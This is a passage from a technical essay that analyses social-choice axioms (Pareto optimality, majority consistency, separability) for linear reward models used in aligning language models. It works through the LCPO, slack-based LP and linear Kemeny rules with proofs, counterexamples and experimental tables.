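Candidate p is still the Condorcet winner, and weights such as (0.2, 0.1, 1) put it first. However, all three voters prefer c to c′, which differ only in the third feature, so PO requires a negative third weight. That makes the reward of p negative, while the rewards of a, b and c still add up to zero, so at least one of them ranks above p. A rule therefore cannot both respect the unanimous preference and rank the Condorcet winner first.

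PMC cannot conflict with PO in this way, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference, so a majority ranking always respects it. Majority consistency is also compatible with PO, since copying the ranking of a voter in the majority satisfies both. But majority consistency is a weak requirement. It places no constraint on the examples above, where no candidate has more than one of the three first places.

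### Losses that count majorities

A small change to the loss is enough for PMC. Instead of adding a term for every voter, Ge and colleagues add one term for each pair on which there is a strict majority:

L_maj(θ) = Σ ℓ(r_θ(b) − r_θ(a)),

where the sum runs over the pairs in which a majority prefers a to b. Their Theorem 3.6 states that a rule minimising this loss satisfies PMC if ℓ is nondecreasing and ℓ(0) is above the lower limit of ℓ. The loss need not be convex.

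Suppose a majority ranking exists and θ produces it. Every term then has a negative argument, so scaling θ up brings every term arbitrarily close to the lower limit of ℓ. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority preference, and the term for that pair is at least ℓ(0). The total for such a ranking therefore stays above the limit, so the rule must return the majority ranking.

This argument fails with the ordinary loss because disagreement among voters keeps θ finite. The majority version has no terms for voters who disagree with the majority. In the six-candidate example where the Bradley–Terry reward reversed a unanimous preference, the majority version returns the majority's exact ranking and so preserves that preference.

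*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers already use something close to this method, replacing the individual votes on each comparison with the majority's choice before they fit a Bradley–Terry reward. If each response's reward can be set independently, this reproduces the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins and satisfies PO. With linear rewards, PO is no longer guaranteed.

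### Why majority preferences are not enough for Pareto optimality

By Theorem 3.7 of Ge and colleagues, every majority-only linear rule fails Pareto optimality. This includes the majority-based losses, as long as they break ties consistently.

The proof uses nine candidates with four features. Eight of them, c₁⁺ to c₄⁺ and c₁⁻ to c₄⁻, lie at the standard unit vectors and their negatives, and the ninth, c*, lies at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). As before, c* can never come first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other candidates always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight.

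Five voters submit rankings of a common form: one plus candidate, then c*, then the other three plus candidates, then the minus candidates in the reverse order of the plus candidates. The digits 2134, for example, stand for

c₂⁺ ≻ c* ≻ c₁⁺ ≻ c₃⁺ ≻ c₄⁺ ≻ c₄⁻ ≻ c₃⁻ ≻ c₁⁻ ≻ c₂⁻.

All such rankings are feasible. Assigning the weights 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the features in the order of the digits produces each ranking and gives c* a reward of 0.32.

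The majority preferences are the same in every profile of the proof. Candidate c* beats all the others, and each plus candidate beats each minus candidate. Among the plus candidates, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, while 1 also beats 3 and 2 also beats 4. The minus candidates have the reverse preferences. Four different profiles produce this pattern:

| Candidate that never comes first | Rankings of the five voters |
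|---|---|
| c₁⁺ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| c₂⁺ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| c₃⁺ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| c₄⁺ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

Here is the check for the first profile, where the column for 4123 stands for two voters:

| Majority preference | 2134 | 3124 | 3241 | 4123 (two voters) | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | no | yes | no | yes | 3 |
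| 2 over 3 | yes | no | no | yes | 3 |
| 3 over 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 4 over 1 | no | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 1 over 3 | yes | no | no | yes | 3 |
| 2 over 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |

A plus candidate ranks above c* only on the ballots that put the plus candidate first. In this profile, c₁⁺ never comes first, c₂⁺ comes first once, and c₃⁺ and c₄⁺ come first twice each. So c* beats them 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 and 3–2, respectively.

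A majority-only rule must return the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking puts some candidate above c*. If this candidate is c₁⁺, the rule violates PO on the first profile, where every voter prefers c* to c₁⁺. If it is another plus candidate, the rule violates PO on the profile in that candidate's row. If it is a minus candidate, the rule violates PO on all four profiles, because every voter in them prefers c* to every minus candidate.

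Minimizing the majority-based Bradley–Terry loss on these majority preferences gives c₁⁺ and c₂⁺ a reward of about 2.8 each and c* about 1.9. This ranks c₁⁺ above c*, even though all five voters in the first profile prefer c* to c₁⁺.

For each of the four profiles, some feasible ranking satisfies PO, since any voter's own ranking does. But no single ranking satisfies PO for all four, and the rule doesn't have enough information to tell the profiles apart.

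### The cycle is not essential

In the main text, Ge and colleagues describe the construction as a profile with an infeasible majority ranking. But the preferences in their appendix have no majority ranking, because c₁⁺, c₂⁺, c₃⁺ and c₄⁺ form a cycle. The proof still works with the cycle, but a simpler choice of ballots matches that description.

Let each voter put one plus candidate first, c* second, and the other plus candidates in numerical order, with the minus candidates reversed as before. Pick any plus candidate to leave out of first place, and divide the five first places among the other three as two, two and one. A plus candidate then ranks below a higher-numbered one only on ballots that put the latter first, and there are at most two of these. Whichever candidate is left out, the majority ranking is

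c* ≻ c₁⁺ ≻ c₂⁺ ≻ c₃⁺ ≻ c₄⁺ ≻ c₄⁻ ≻ c₃⁻ ≻ c₂⁻ ≻ c₁⁻,

and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Majority-only rules can therefore fail PO even when majority preferences are perfectly consistent. The minus candidates are also unnecessary if c* moves to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), the average of the four plus candidates, which leaves an example with five candidates.

This version also shows why the construction has four plus candidates. Every ballot ranks a plus candidate above c*, but c* keeps its majority over each plus candidate only if that candidate ranks above it on at most two of the five ballots. With three plus candidates, one of which never comes first, the other two could take at most four of the five first places.

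### The same rules in ordinary voting

The Copeland rule is a majority-only rule that satisfies PO when every ranking is available. As with the Borda count, if every voter prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every third candidate, so a beats every candidate that b beats. It also beats b, so it has at least one more win than b and ranks higher. On the nine candidates above, the Copeland rule puts c* first with eight wins.

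Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016), in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, determined which candidates are safe to elect in ordinary voting when only majority preferences are known. A candidate is safe if no profile with those majority preferences has another candidate that every voter prefers to it. When there are no tied pairs, candidate x covers candidate y if x beats y and every candidate that y beats. The safe candidates are exactly those in the uncovered set, meaning those that no other candidate covers.

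In the nine-candidate example, c* is the Condorcet winner, so it covers every other candidate and is the only safe winner. But no linear reward can put c* first. Brandt and colleagues also show that for any majority preferences there is a profile in which every covered candidate is unanimously ranked below some other candidate. In this example, that profile would have c* first on every ballot, but no linear voter can rank c* first. Ge and colleagues therefore need several profiles to rule out the possible outputs one by one.

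The theorem also weakens one argument for PMC. Ge and colleagues point out that a majority-only rule that satisfied PO would also satisfy PMC. If a feasible majority ranking exists, such a rule must return the same result as it would if every voter submitted that ranking, and PO then forces it to return the ranking. In ordinary voting, anyone who accepts PO and the restriction to majority preferences must therefore accept PMC. In the linear model, no rule can meet both conditions, so PMC needs a different defence.

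A linear rule that satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) must use more information than the majority's choice on each pair. Adding information about which preferences are unanimous is enough. Ge and colleagues do this in a modified Copeland rule called leximax Copeland subject to PO.

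## Two methods built to satisfy both axioms

LCPO adapts the Copeland rule to the linear model. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It satisfies both core axioms if every voter's ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues remove the need for this condition by adding a separate correction to each candidate's reward, but the corrected reward is no longer linear.

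### How LCPO fills the ranking

Sorting the candidates by Copeland score (the number of majority wins) may give an infeasible ranking, so Ge and colleagues fill the places one at a time, from the top:

1. List the unanimous pairs, meaning every pair (a, b) such that all voters rank a above b.
2. Try the candidates for first place in order of their scores. A candidate passes if some θ ranks it above all the others and respects every unanimous pair. The first candidate to pass takes the place.
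3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way from the remaining candidates, then third place, and so on.

Each check is a linear program with d variables, the weights. To test candidate c for the next place, the program looks for a θ with

⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ ≥ 1

for every unanimous pair (a, b), for every placed candidate a and each candidate b below it, and for a = c and each other candidate b that has no place yet. The number 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying θ by a large number widens every gap. With m candidates, LCPO runs at most m(m + 1)/2 of these programs, so it takes polynomial time.

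The seven-candidate example, in which no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, shows the rule at work. The majority ranking there is

a* ≻ c₁⁺ ≻ c₂⁺ ≻ c₃⁺ ≻ c₃⁻ ≻ c₂⁻ ≻ c₁⁻,

so the scores run from 6 for a* down to 0 for c₁⁻. All three voters prefer a* and the plus candidates to the minus candidates, and they agree on nothing else.

LCPO first tries a*, which fails because no weights can put it first. Next comes c₁⁺, which passes because voter 1 ranks it first. Candidate a* then takes second place, and the others follow in order of score. The output is

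c₁⁺ ≻ a* ≻ c₂⁺ ≻ c₃⁺ ≻ c₃⁻ ≻ c₂⁻ ≻ c₁⁻,

which is voter 1's ranking. It reverses one majority preference, that of a* over c₁⁺. Every feasible ranking reverses at least one, so no linear rule could do better here.

LCPO avoids the theorem against majority-only rules because it also uses the unanimous pairs. Take the five-candidate version of that proof, with c₁ to c₄ at the four unit vectors and c* at their average, and let five voters submit these rankings:

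- two submit c₂ ≻ c* ≻ c₁ ≻ c₃ ≻ c₄,
- two submit c₃ ≻ c* ≻ c₁ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₄,
- one submits c₄ ≻ c* ≻ c₁ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₃.

The majority ranking is c* ≻ c₁ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₃ ≻ c₄. Candidate c* cannot come first under any weights, and c₁ cannot come first because every voter prefers c* to it. LCPO therefore starts with c₂ and returns c₂ ≻ c* ≻ c₁ ≻ c₃ ≻ c₄. In another profile with the same majority ranking, some voters put c₁ first and none puts c₄ first. LCPO then returns c₁ ≻ c* ≻ c₂ ≻ c₃ ≻ c₄. A majority-only rule would have to return the same ranking for both profiles.

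### Why LCPO satisfies the four axioms

Theorem 4.3 of Ge and colleagues states that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity.

LCPO satisfies PO by construction, because every voter's ranking is feasible and respects all the unanimous pairs. Once a candidate passes the check, LCPO can always complete the ranking from there.

To show that LCPO satisfies PMC, suppose the majority ranking exists and is feasible. Its top candidate beats all m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on, so ordering the candidates by score gives the majority ranking. That ranking also respects every unanimous preference. So the highest-scoring remaining candidate passes at each position, and LCPO returns the majority ranking.

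For majority consistency, suppose more than half the voters rank a first. Then a beats every other candidate and has the highest score. Candidate a also passes the first check, because any voter who ranks a first has submitted a feasible ranking that respects the unanimous pairs. The published proof uses "at least half", which is not enough. If two voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c and two submit b ≻ c ≻ a, half the voters rank a first, but a ties with both rivals and scores 0, while b scores 1. The theorem still holds because the axiom applies only to candidates whom more than half the voters rank first.

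To prove winner monotonicity, suppose that LCPO ranks a first and one voter then moves a up. Only comparisons between a and the candidates it passes change, so the score of a cannot fall and no other score can rise. If LCPO now tries a candidate before a, it also tried that candidate before a in the old profile and rejected it. All the old unanimous pairs remain, because none of them had a as the lower candidate (otherwise a could not have come first), so LCPO rejects that candidate again. The move may create new unanimous pairs, but a is the upper candidate in each of them, so a still passes and takes first place. The argument requires LCPO to break ties in a fixed order, because otherwise a might lose first place to a candidate with the same score.

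Winner monotonicity demands less here than in ordinary voting, because the voter's new ranking must be feasible too. In the seven-candidate example, LCPO ranks c₁⁺ first, and voter 2 submits

c₂⁺ ≻ a* ≻ c₁⁺ ≻ c₃⁺ ≻ c₃⁻ ≻ c₁⁻ ≻ c₂⁻.

In ordinary voting, the axiom would apply if this voter moved c₁⁺ to the top and kept the other candidates in the same order. No linear voter can make that change, because any θ that ranks c₁⁺ above c₂⁺ also ranks c₁⁻ below c₂⁻. A linear voter who comes to prefer c₁⁺ to c₂⁺ must therefore also reverse the order of c₁⁻ and c₂⁻, and the axiom does not cover such a change. Theorem 4.3 does not establish whether c₁⁺ could lose first place when its support grows in this way.

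### What LCPO requires

The proofs of PO and majority consistency rely on the assumption that every voter's ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can test this assumption without collecting complete rankings. When it fails, there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous preferences, and LCPO then cannot fill even the first place. For example, if a, b and c lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2 and every voter submits b ≻ c ≻ a, no linear reward produces this ranking, so no linear rule satisfies PO.

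Ge and colleagues point out that LCPO does not need complete rankings, only the majority's choice on each pair and the list of unanimous pairs, which developers could estimate from a sample of comparisons. Majorities are easy to estimate this way, but unanimity is not. Suppose three voters have the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. If only the first voter compares a with b, only the second compares b with c, and only the third compares c with a, all three preferences look unanimous. They form a cycle, so LCPO finds no ranking. More comparisons per pair make false unanimity rarer, but true unanimity is also rare in a large group, as Hollender and Kraiczy note. PO then places few constraints on the rule.

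LCPO's ranking does not always determine where a new candidate should be placed, because many weight vectors can produce the same ranking. In the seven-candidate example, (1, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 3, 0.1) both produce LCPO's ranking. A new candidate at (0.25, 0, 0) ranks above c₂⁺ under the first vector, with a reward of 0.25 against 0.2, but below it under the second, with 2.5 against 3. Developers would need a criterion beyond the four axioms to choose between the vectors.

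### Adding a correction to each reward

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as they are and let the reward depart from linearity. Each candidate c gets its own correction ε_c, called slack, so that its reward is

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c.

In the example on the line, θ = 1 and a slack of 1.001 for b give a, b and c the rewards 0, 2.001 and 2, which produces b ≻ c ≻ a. With enough slack, any ranking becomes possible, even if θ is zero. The method therefore looks for the smallest total slack, Σ|ε_c|, that satisfies

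⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η

for every pair (a, b) that the axioms require the reward to rank in that order. The margin η is a small positive number that rules out ties. Every weight must lie between −1 and 1. Without this limit, multiplying θ by a large number would make any margin easy to meet whenever some linear reward fits the preferences.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function matches a set of pairwise preferences if and only if the preferences are transitive, so adding slack cannot resolve a majority cycle. One simple program, which Nasipuri and colleagues call LP1, imposes only the unanimous pairs whenever a cycle exists. It satisfies PO and PMC, but even one cycle makes it drop every constraint that comes from a non-unanimous majority.

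Their second program, LP2, removes fewer constraints. It sorts the candidates by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops only the majority preferences that run against this order. Consider the earlier profile of three voters:

- a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ e
- a ≻ c ≻ e ≻ b
- e ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a

Candidate a has no defeats, and b, c and e have two each, because b beats c, c beats e and e beats b. If ties follow the alphabet, the order is a, b, c, e, and LP2 drops only the preference for e over b. LP1 would impose no constraints here, since the voters are not unanimous on any pair.

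Sorting by defeats never drops a unanimous preference, because if every voter prefers x to y, then y has more defeats than x. The Copeland rule satisfies PO in ordinary voting for the same reason. A Condorcet winner has no defeats and comes first in the order, so LP2 keeps all of the winner's victories. The corrected reward therefore satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency for any candidate positions and any votes.

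The result is consistent with the theorem that majority-only linear rules fail PO. LP2 can work from majority preferences alone, but its output need not be linear. Slack makes every ranking available, so a majority-only rule can satisfy PO.

### How much slack the axioms require

Setting θ to zero and spacing the rewards η apart, symmetrically around zero, satisfies all the constraints. With five candidates, the corrections are 2η, η, 0, −η and −2η, and their absolute values add up to 6η. With m candidates, the total is η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, so the minimum total correction in LP2 is at most this amount.

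Nasipuri and colleagues also construct profiles that need at least half as much slack. All voters submit the same ranking, but the candidates are so close together that no permitted weights can separate any two of them by more than η/2, so slack has to supply at least η/2 between each candidate and the next.

They conclude that the total slack is bounded by a constant if η is at most of order 1/m². This bound is a poor measure of how well a linear reward fits, because it shrinks with η. In the five-candidate example with c*, the smallest total slack is 2.5η. Reducing the margin η makes this slack arbitrarily small, but no linear reward produces the majority ranking.

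Slack can also be positive when a linear reward fits. In the six-candidate example where the Bradley–Terry reward reversed a unanimous preference, the weights (0.25, 1) produce the majority ranking. The smallest gap between neighbours is 0.025, and no permitted weights give a larger one. LP2 therefore needs slack if and only if η is greater than 0.025. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that whenever a linear reward fits, the slack is zero exactly when η is no larger than the best margin that permitted weights can achieve. Slack totals are therefore comparable only between datasets with the same η and similarly scaled features.

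### Why the linear part can still violate the axioms

Only the candidates in the data have slack values, so developers can score a new response using only the linear part, θ. The guarantees of LP2 do not apply to θ alone.

One reason is that LP2 minimises the size of the corrections, not the number of pairs that θ reverses. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four candidates, where the single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60 for c₁ to c₄. The voter submits c₃ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₄ ≻ c₁. With η = 1, the LP2 solution is θ ≈ −0.016, with a total slack of 3.03. A negative weight produces c₁ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₃ ≻ c₄, which reverses four of the six pairs. A positive weight would reverse only two but require more slack, because c₄ lies so far from the others.

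Their third program, LP3, adds a penalty for the pairs that the linear part gets wrong. It minimises

Σ|ε_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩),

where the second sum runs over the same pairs as the constraints of LP2. With λ = 30, it chooses θ ≈ 0.016 in the example, which reverses only two pairs, and the slack rises to 4.95. Nasipuri and colleagues first write the penalty as a count of the pairs that miss the margin, and prove that a large enough λ then minimises this count. Since that version is hard to solve, they replace the count with the total shortfall, which no longer guarantees the minimum. The total slack under LP3 never exceeds (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, however large λ is, where Δ is the largest distance between the two candidates in any constrained pair.

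The penalty in LP3 is a hinge loss on majority preferences, one of the majority-based losses that Ge and colleagues studied, so their theorem against majority-only rules applies to the linear part. The five-candidate profile given for LCPO shows the consequence. With η = 0.1, LP2 can choose the weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and a slack of 0.25 for c*:

| Candidate | Linear part | Slack | Corrected reward |
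|---|---|---|---|
| c* | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| c₁ | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| c₂ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| c₃ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| c₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected reward produces the majority ranking, but the linear part ranks c₁ above c* even though all five voters prefer c* to c₁. Every other optimal solution has the same linear ranking. For every λ, LP3 has the same problem on this profile or on another with the same majority preferences.

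Nasipuri and colleagues write that their method loses nothing where LCPO applies. This is true of the corrected reward but not of the linear part, because every ranking in this profile is feasible and LCPO returns a linear reward that satisfies PO.

### Tests on simulated and real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues compared the linear parts of LP2 and LP3 with a linear Bradley–Terry reward, but did not test LCPO. In the main simulation, 11 voters ranked 50 candidates with 25 random features. The researchers drew a reference ranking from a random linear reward and scattered the voters' rankings around it, varying the scatter from none to complete randomness. Over 20 repetitions at each level, LP3 reversed the fewest unanimous and majority preferences, LP2 used the least slack, and the Bradley–Terry reward reversed substantially more pairs, especially when the voters disagreed strongly. With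 six candidates and five features, where every ranking is feasible, LP2 and LP3 reversed none.

The real data, the rankings of four statements by groups of five people mentioned earlier, come from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to help groups find common ground. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of the 2,710 elections in the dataset at a time and set the margin to 0.00001. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each linear reward reversed with all 768 features:

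| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP2 | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 | 0.00207 |
| LP3 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 0.00249 |
| Bradley–Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 | none |

The headline reduction in violations is 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%, or about 92% of the Bradley–Terry reversals. LP2's slack is also small by a more useful standard than the general bound. With θ at zero, four statements need a slack of at most 4η, so 500 elections need at most 0.02, and LP2 used about a tenth of that.

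The advantage is much smaller with fewer features. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the test after compressing the 768 features:

| Features | All pairs, LP3 | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, LP3 | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 200 | 22.12 | 24.40 | 8.44 | 6.70 |
| 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |

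In all four rows, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed fewer unanimous preferences than LP3, probably because it counts votes. Five votes for the same statement affect its weights more than a three-to-two split, whereas LP3 gives both pairs the same penalty. An obvious change to try is a heavier LP3 penalty on unanimous pairs.

The low reversal rates at 768 features are probably due largely to the number of features. Four statements have three independent reward gaps, so 500 elections have 1,500, and with 1,500 features in general position a linear reward could fit any rankings, even random ones. The reversal rate seems to depend on the ratio of features to gaps. At one feature for every three gaps, LP3 reversed 14.51% of the pairs in samples of 100 elections and 13.31% in samples of 500. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals on the same rankings they used to fit the rewards, so the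 low rates do not show how often θ would reverse people's preferences between new statements, and predicting those preferences is the task that requires a linear reward.

The Bradley–Terry baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be, because its weights had to lie between −1 and 1 and the optimiser ran for at most 100 steps. Halpern and colleagues note that in practice developers often train the features along with the reward, which gives the model more freedom than any method in this test had.

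### What compatibility leaves open

In the linear model, LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity whenever the voters' rankings are feasible, so accepting PMC does not require giving up any of the other three. An argument that PMC requires giving up too much must therefore appeal to some other axiom. Separability and IIA are the obvious candidates, since LCPO violates both.

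## Merging two groups that agree: three rules compared

LCPO violates separability because it can return the same ranking for two groups of voters and a different one when the groups vote together. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) motivates the axiom with two committees that meet separately and then together. For a reward model, the committees could be annotators in two countries. A developer who got the same ranking from each country would have trouble explaining to either group why pooling the data reversed part of it.

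### How LCPO breaks the agreement

Ge and colleagues use seven candidates, a to g, placed at the unit vectors of a seven-dimensional space. Every ranking is then feasible, and LCPO coincides with the ordinary Copeland rule. One group has five voters and the other has three.

| | Five voters | Three voters | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1–4 | 2–1 | 3–5 |
| b against f | 2–3 | 3–0 | 5–3 |
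| b against g | 2–3 | 3–0 | 5–3 |
| Copeland score of a | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Copeland score of b | 4 | 5 | 6 |

With ties broken alphabetically, each group separately yields a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ f ≻ g, but merging the groups puts b above a.

The reversal happens because Copeland scores count wins and ignore margins. In the larger group, b loses two points because f and g each beat it by one vote, but gains only one point for its 4–1 win over a. The three extra voters overturn both narrow defeats but not the large win.

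A supporter of the Copeland rule can reply that ranking b first is reasonable because b beats every other candidate in the merged electorate. The reply has some merit, since any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner will sometimes change the winner when two groups that agree are merged.

### Agreement on a winner and agreement on a ranking

Young and Levenglick distinguish two versions of the axiom. In one, if both groups elect a, the merged group must elect a. The other, which Ge and colleagues adopt, applies only if the groups agree on the whole ranking.

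The version for winners conflicts with Condorcet consistency. An example with nine voters shows the idea of the proof. In a group of six, two voters submit each of the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. The majority preferences form a cycle, so a Condorcet-consistent rule may elect any of the three candidates. Suppose it elects a (the other cases differ only in the names). In a second group, two voters submit a ≻ c ≻ b and one submits c ≻ a ≻ b, so a is the Condorcet winner. But in the merged group c beats both a and b by five votes to four, so the rule must elect c even though both groups elected a.

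*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that five voters suffice for the conflict if the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. One of its profiles also shows why rules that award points for each place cannot be Condorcet-consistent. Two voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c, and one voter submits each of b ≻ a ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. Candidate a beats each rival 3–2, but a and b both have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every such rule gives them equal scores. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that the conflict disappears if a rule may choose a lottery over the candidates, but a linear rule has to return a single ranking.

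The version for rankings is easier to satisfy. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a voter orders a pair the other way. In the nine-voter example, if the rule puts a first for the group of six, its ranking for that group is a ≻ b ≻ c. Its ranking for the group of three is a ≻ c ≻ b. Because these rankings differ, the rule can put c first after the merger without violating separability.

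Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that is neutral (it treats all candidates alike), separable and Condorcet. Their versions of the last two conditions also cover ties. Under the Condorcet condition, a ranking may not place y immediately above x if a majority prefers x to y. This implies PMC, because if a majority ranking exists, every other ranking places some candidate immediately above one that a majority prefers to it.

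Kemeny's rule also satisfies PO. If every voter prefers x to y but a ranking places y above x, swapping the two removes one disagreement with each voter. The swap also changes how x and y compare with the candidates ranked between them, but these changes add no net disagreements. So PO, PMC and separability are compatible in ordinary voting.

The uniqueness theorem does not carry over to linear rules. Neutrality applies to any renaming of the candidates, but renaming can turn a feasible ranking into an infeasible one. The Condorcet condition fails whenever the majority ranking is infeasible, because every other ranking puts some neighbouring pair in the opposite order to the majority ranking.

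### Linear Kemeny

Linear Kemeny adapts the Kemeny rule by returning the feasible ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters. Ge and colleagues prove that it satisfies PMC and separability. A majority ranking has the fewest possible disagreements on every pair, so linear Kemeny returns it whenever it is feasible. Separability holds because the merged group's disagreements are the sum of the two groups' disagreements, so a ranking that minimises them in each group also minimises them in the merged group. Breaking ties by a fixed order over rankings preserves separability.

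The argument works for any set of available rankings and any way of measuring disagreement. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) proves a similar result for collective answers to any set of logically connected questions. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) notes that the same property holds for every rule that gives each ranking a score from each voter, adds up the scores, and picks the ranking with the best total.

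Linear Kemeny also satisfies winner monotonicity. If a voter moves the winner, *a*, up past *k* candidates, every ranking with *a* first has *k* fewer disagreements, and no ranking's total falls by more than *k*.

PO fails because exchanging two candidates may produce an infeasible ranking. The counterexample of Ge and colleagues has 20 candidates, seven features and six voters. Candidates 1 and 2 have the same value on features 1 and 2 respectively, and zero elsewhere, so 1 ranks above 2 exactly when θ₁ > θ₂. The other 18 candidates form six groups of three. In the first group, candidate 3 has only feature 2, candidate 5 has only feature 3, in the same amount, and candidate 4 lies halfway between them. Weights with θ₂ > θ₃ therefore produce 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 5, and weights with θ₂ < θ₃ reverse this order. The order within the next group depends on θ₃ and θ₄ in the same way, and so on to the last group,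 where it depends on θ₇ and θ₁.

Ranking all the candidates in numerical order would require

θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ > θ₄ > θ₅ > θ₆ > θ₇ > θ₁,

which is impossible, so at least one link must break. All six voters have θ₁ > θ₂, and each breaks a different one of the other six links. The first voter, for example, has weights (2, 1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3) and reverses only candidates 3, 4 and 5. The feature values shrink by a factor of ten from one group to the next, while every weight is between 1 and 7, so the voters agree on every comparison between groups.

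We can now count the disagreements. Numerical order, if it were feasible, would have 18, three for each voter. Breaking the link between θ₁ and θ₂ reverses one pair on which all six voters agree and adds 6. Breaking any other link reverses three pairs, each of which five voters order one way and one voter the other, and adds

3 × (5 − 1) = 12.

The feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements therefore breaks the unanimous link. Weights (1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2) produce this ranking, which has 24 disagreements, whereas each voter's own ranking has 30. It puts candidate 2 first although all six voters put candidate 1 first, so linear Kemeny violates majority consistency as well as PO.

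The published table gives candidate 1 eight coordinates and every other candidate seven. Each voter has seven weights, so the extra zero is evidently a misprint, and the example works without it. The example could also be smaller. With five features, four voters and 14 candidates arranged in the same way, breaking the unanimous link adds 4 disagreements, and breaking any other link adds 3 × (3 − 1) = 6.

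Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute in general. The linear version is easier when there are few features, because the number of feasible rankings is then polynomial in the number of candidates and a program can check them all. This approach does not help when there are hundreds of features.

### Forcing linear Kemeny to respect unanimity

Ge and colleagues show that linear Kemeny loses separability if, like LCPO, it may choose only among rankings that respect the unanimous preferences.

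In the example with six voters, the restriction rules out placing candidate 2 above candidate 1. Of the remaining rankings, the voters' own six have the fewest disagreements, and they tie. Suppose we break the tie in favor of the first voter's ranking, which reverses candidates 3, 4 and 5. In a second group of three voters, two submit that same ranking and the third has weights (1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2), which reverse only candidates 1 and 2. The table shows how many disagreements each reversal adds to the total for numerical order.

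| Candidates reversed | Six voters | Three voters | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6, not allowed | 1 | 7 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| Any other group of three | 12 | 9 | 21 |

Each group alone reverses 3, 4 and 5. Together they reverse 1 and 2, because the third voter of the second group ends the unanimity that protected candidate 1. If the tie among the six voters is broken in favor of another ranking, the same argument works with that ranking in the second group.

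The merged result also violates majority consistency, since eight of the nine voters put candidate 1 first.

The disagreements in the table add up across the groups, as separability requires. The PO restriction doesn't add up in this way, because a preference that is unanimous in one group may not be unanimous in the merged group. Imposing PO as a constraint on an additive rule can therefore make the rule non-separable, though this does not prove that PO and separability are incompatible.

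### Leximax plurality

Leximax plurality fills the ranking from the top, as LCPO does, but considers candidates in order of their first-place votes. Each position goes to the candidate with the most among those that some θ can put there, given the positions already filled. The rule ignores unanimous preferences.

Ge and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. The candidate with the most first places always comes first, because somebody submitted a feasible ranking with that candidate on top, and the first two properties follow. For separability, first places add up when groups merge, so a candidate with more of them than another in both groups also has more in the merged group. The candidates who can fill a position depend only on the features and the earlier positions. The rule therefore fills each position for the merged group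 as it did for the separate groups, provided it breaks ties in a fixed order.

Leximax plurality fails both PMC and PO because it uses only the top of each ballot. In the five-voter profile used to introduce PMC, the majority ranking is b ≻ a ≻ c, but leximax plurality ranks b last because b has only one first place, while a and c have two each. For PO, suppose every voter submits a ≻ c ≻ b. Neither b nor c has a first place, and an alphabetical tie-break puts b above c.

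### Adding up vectors

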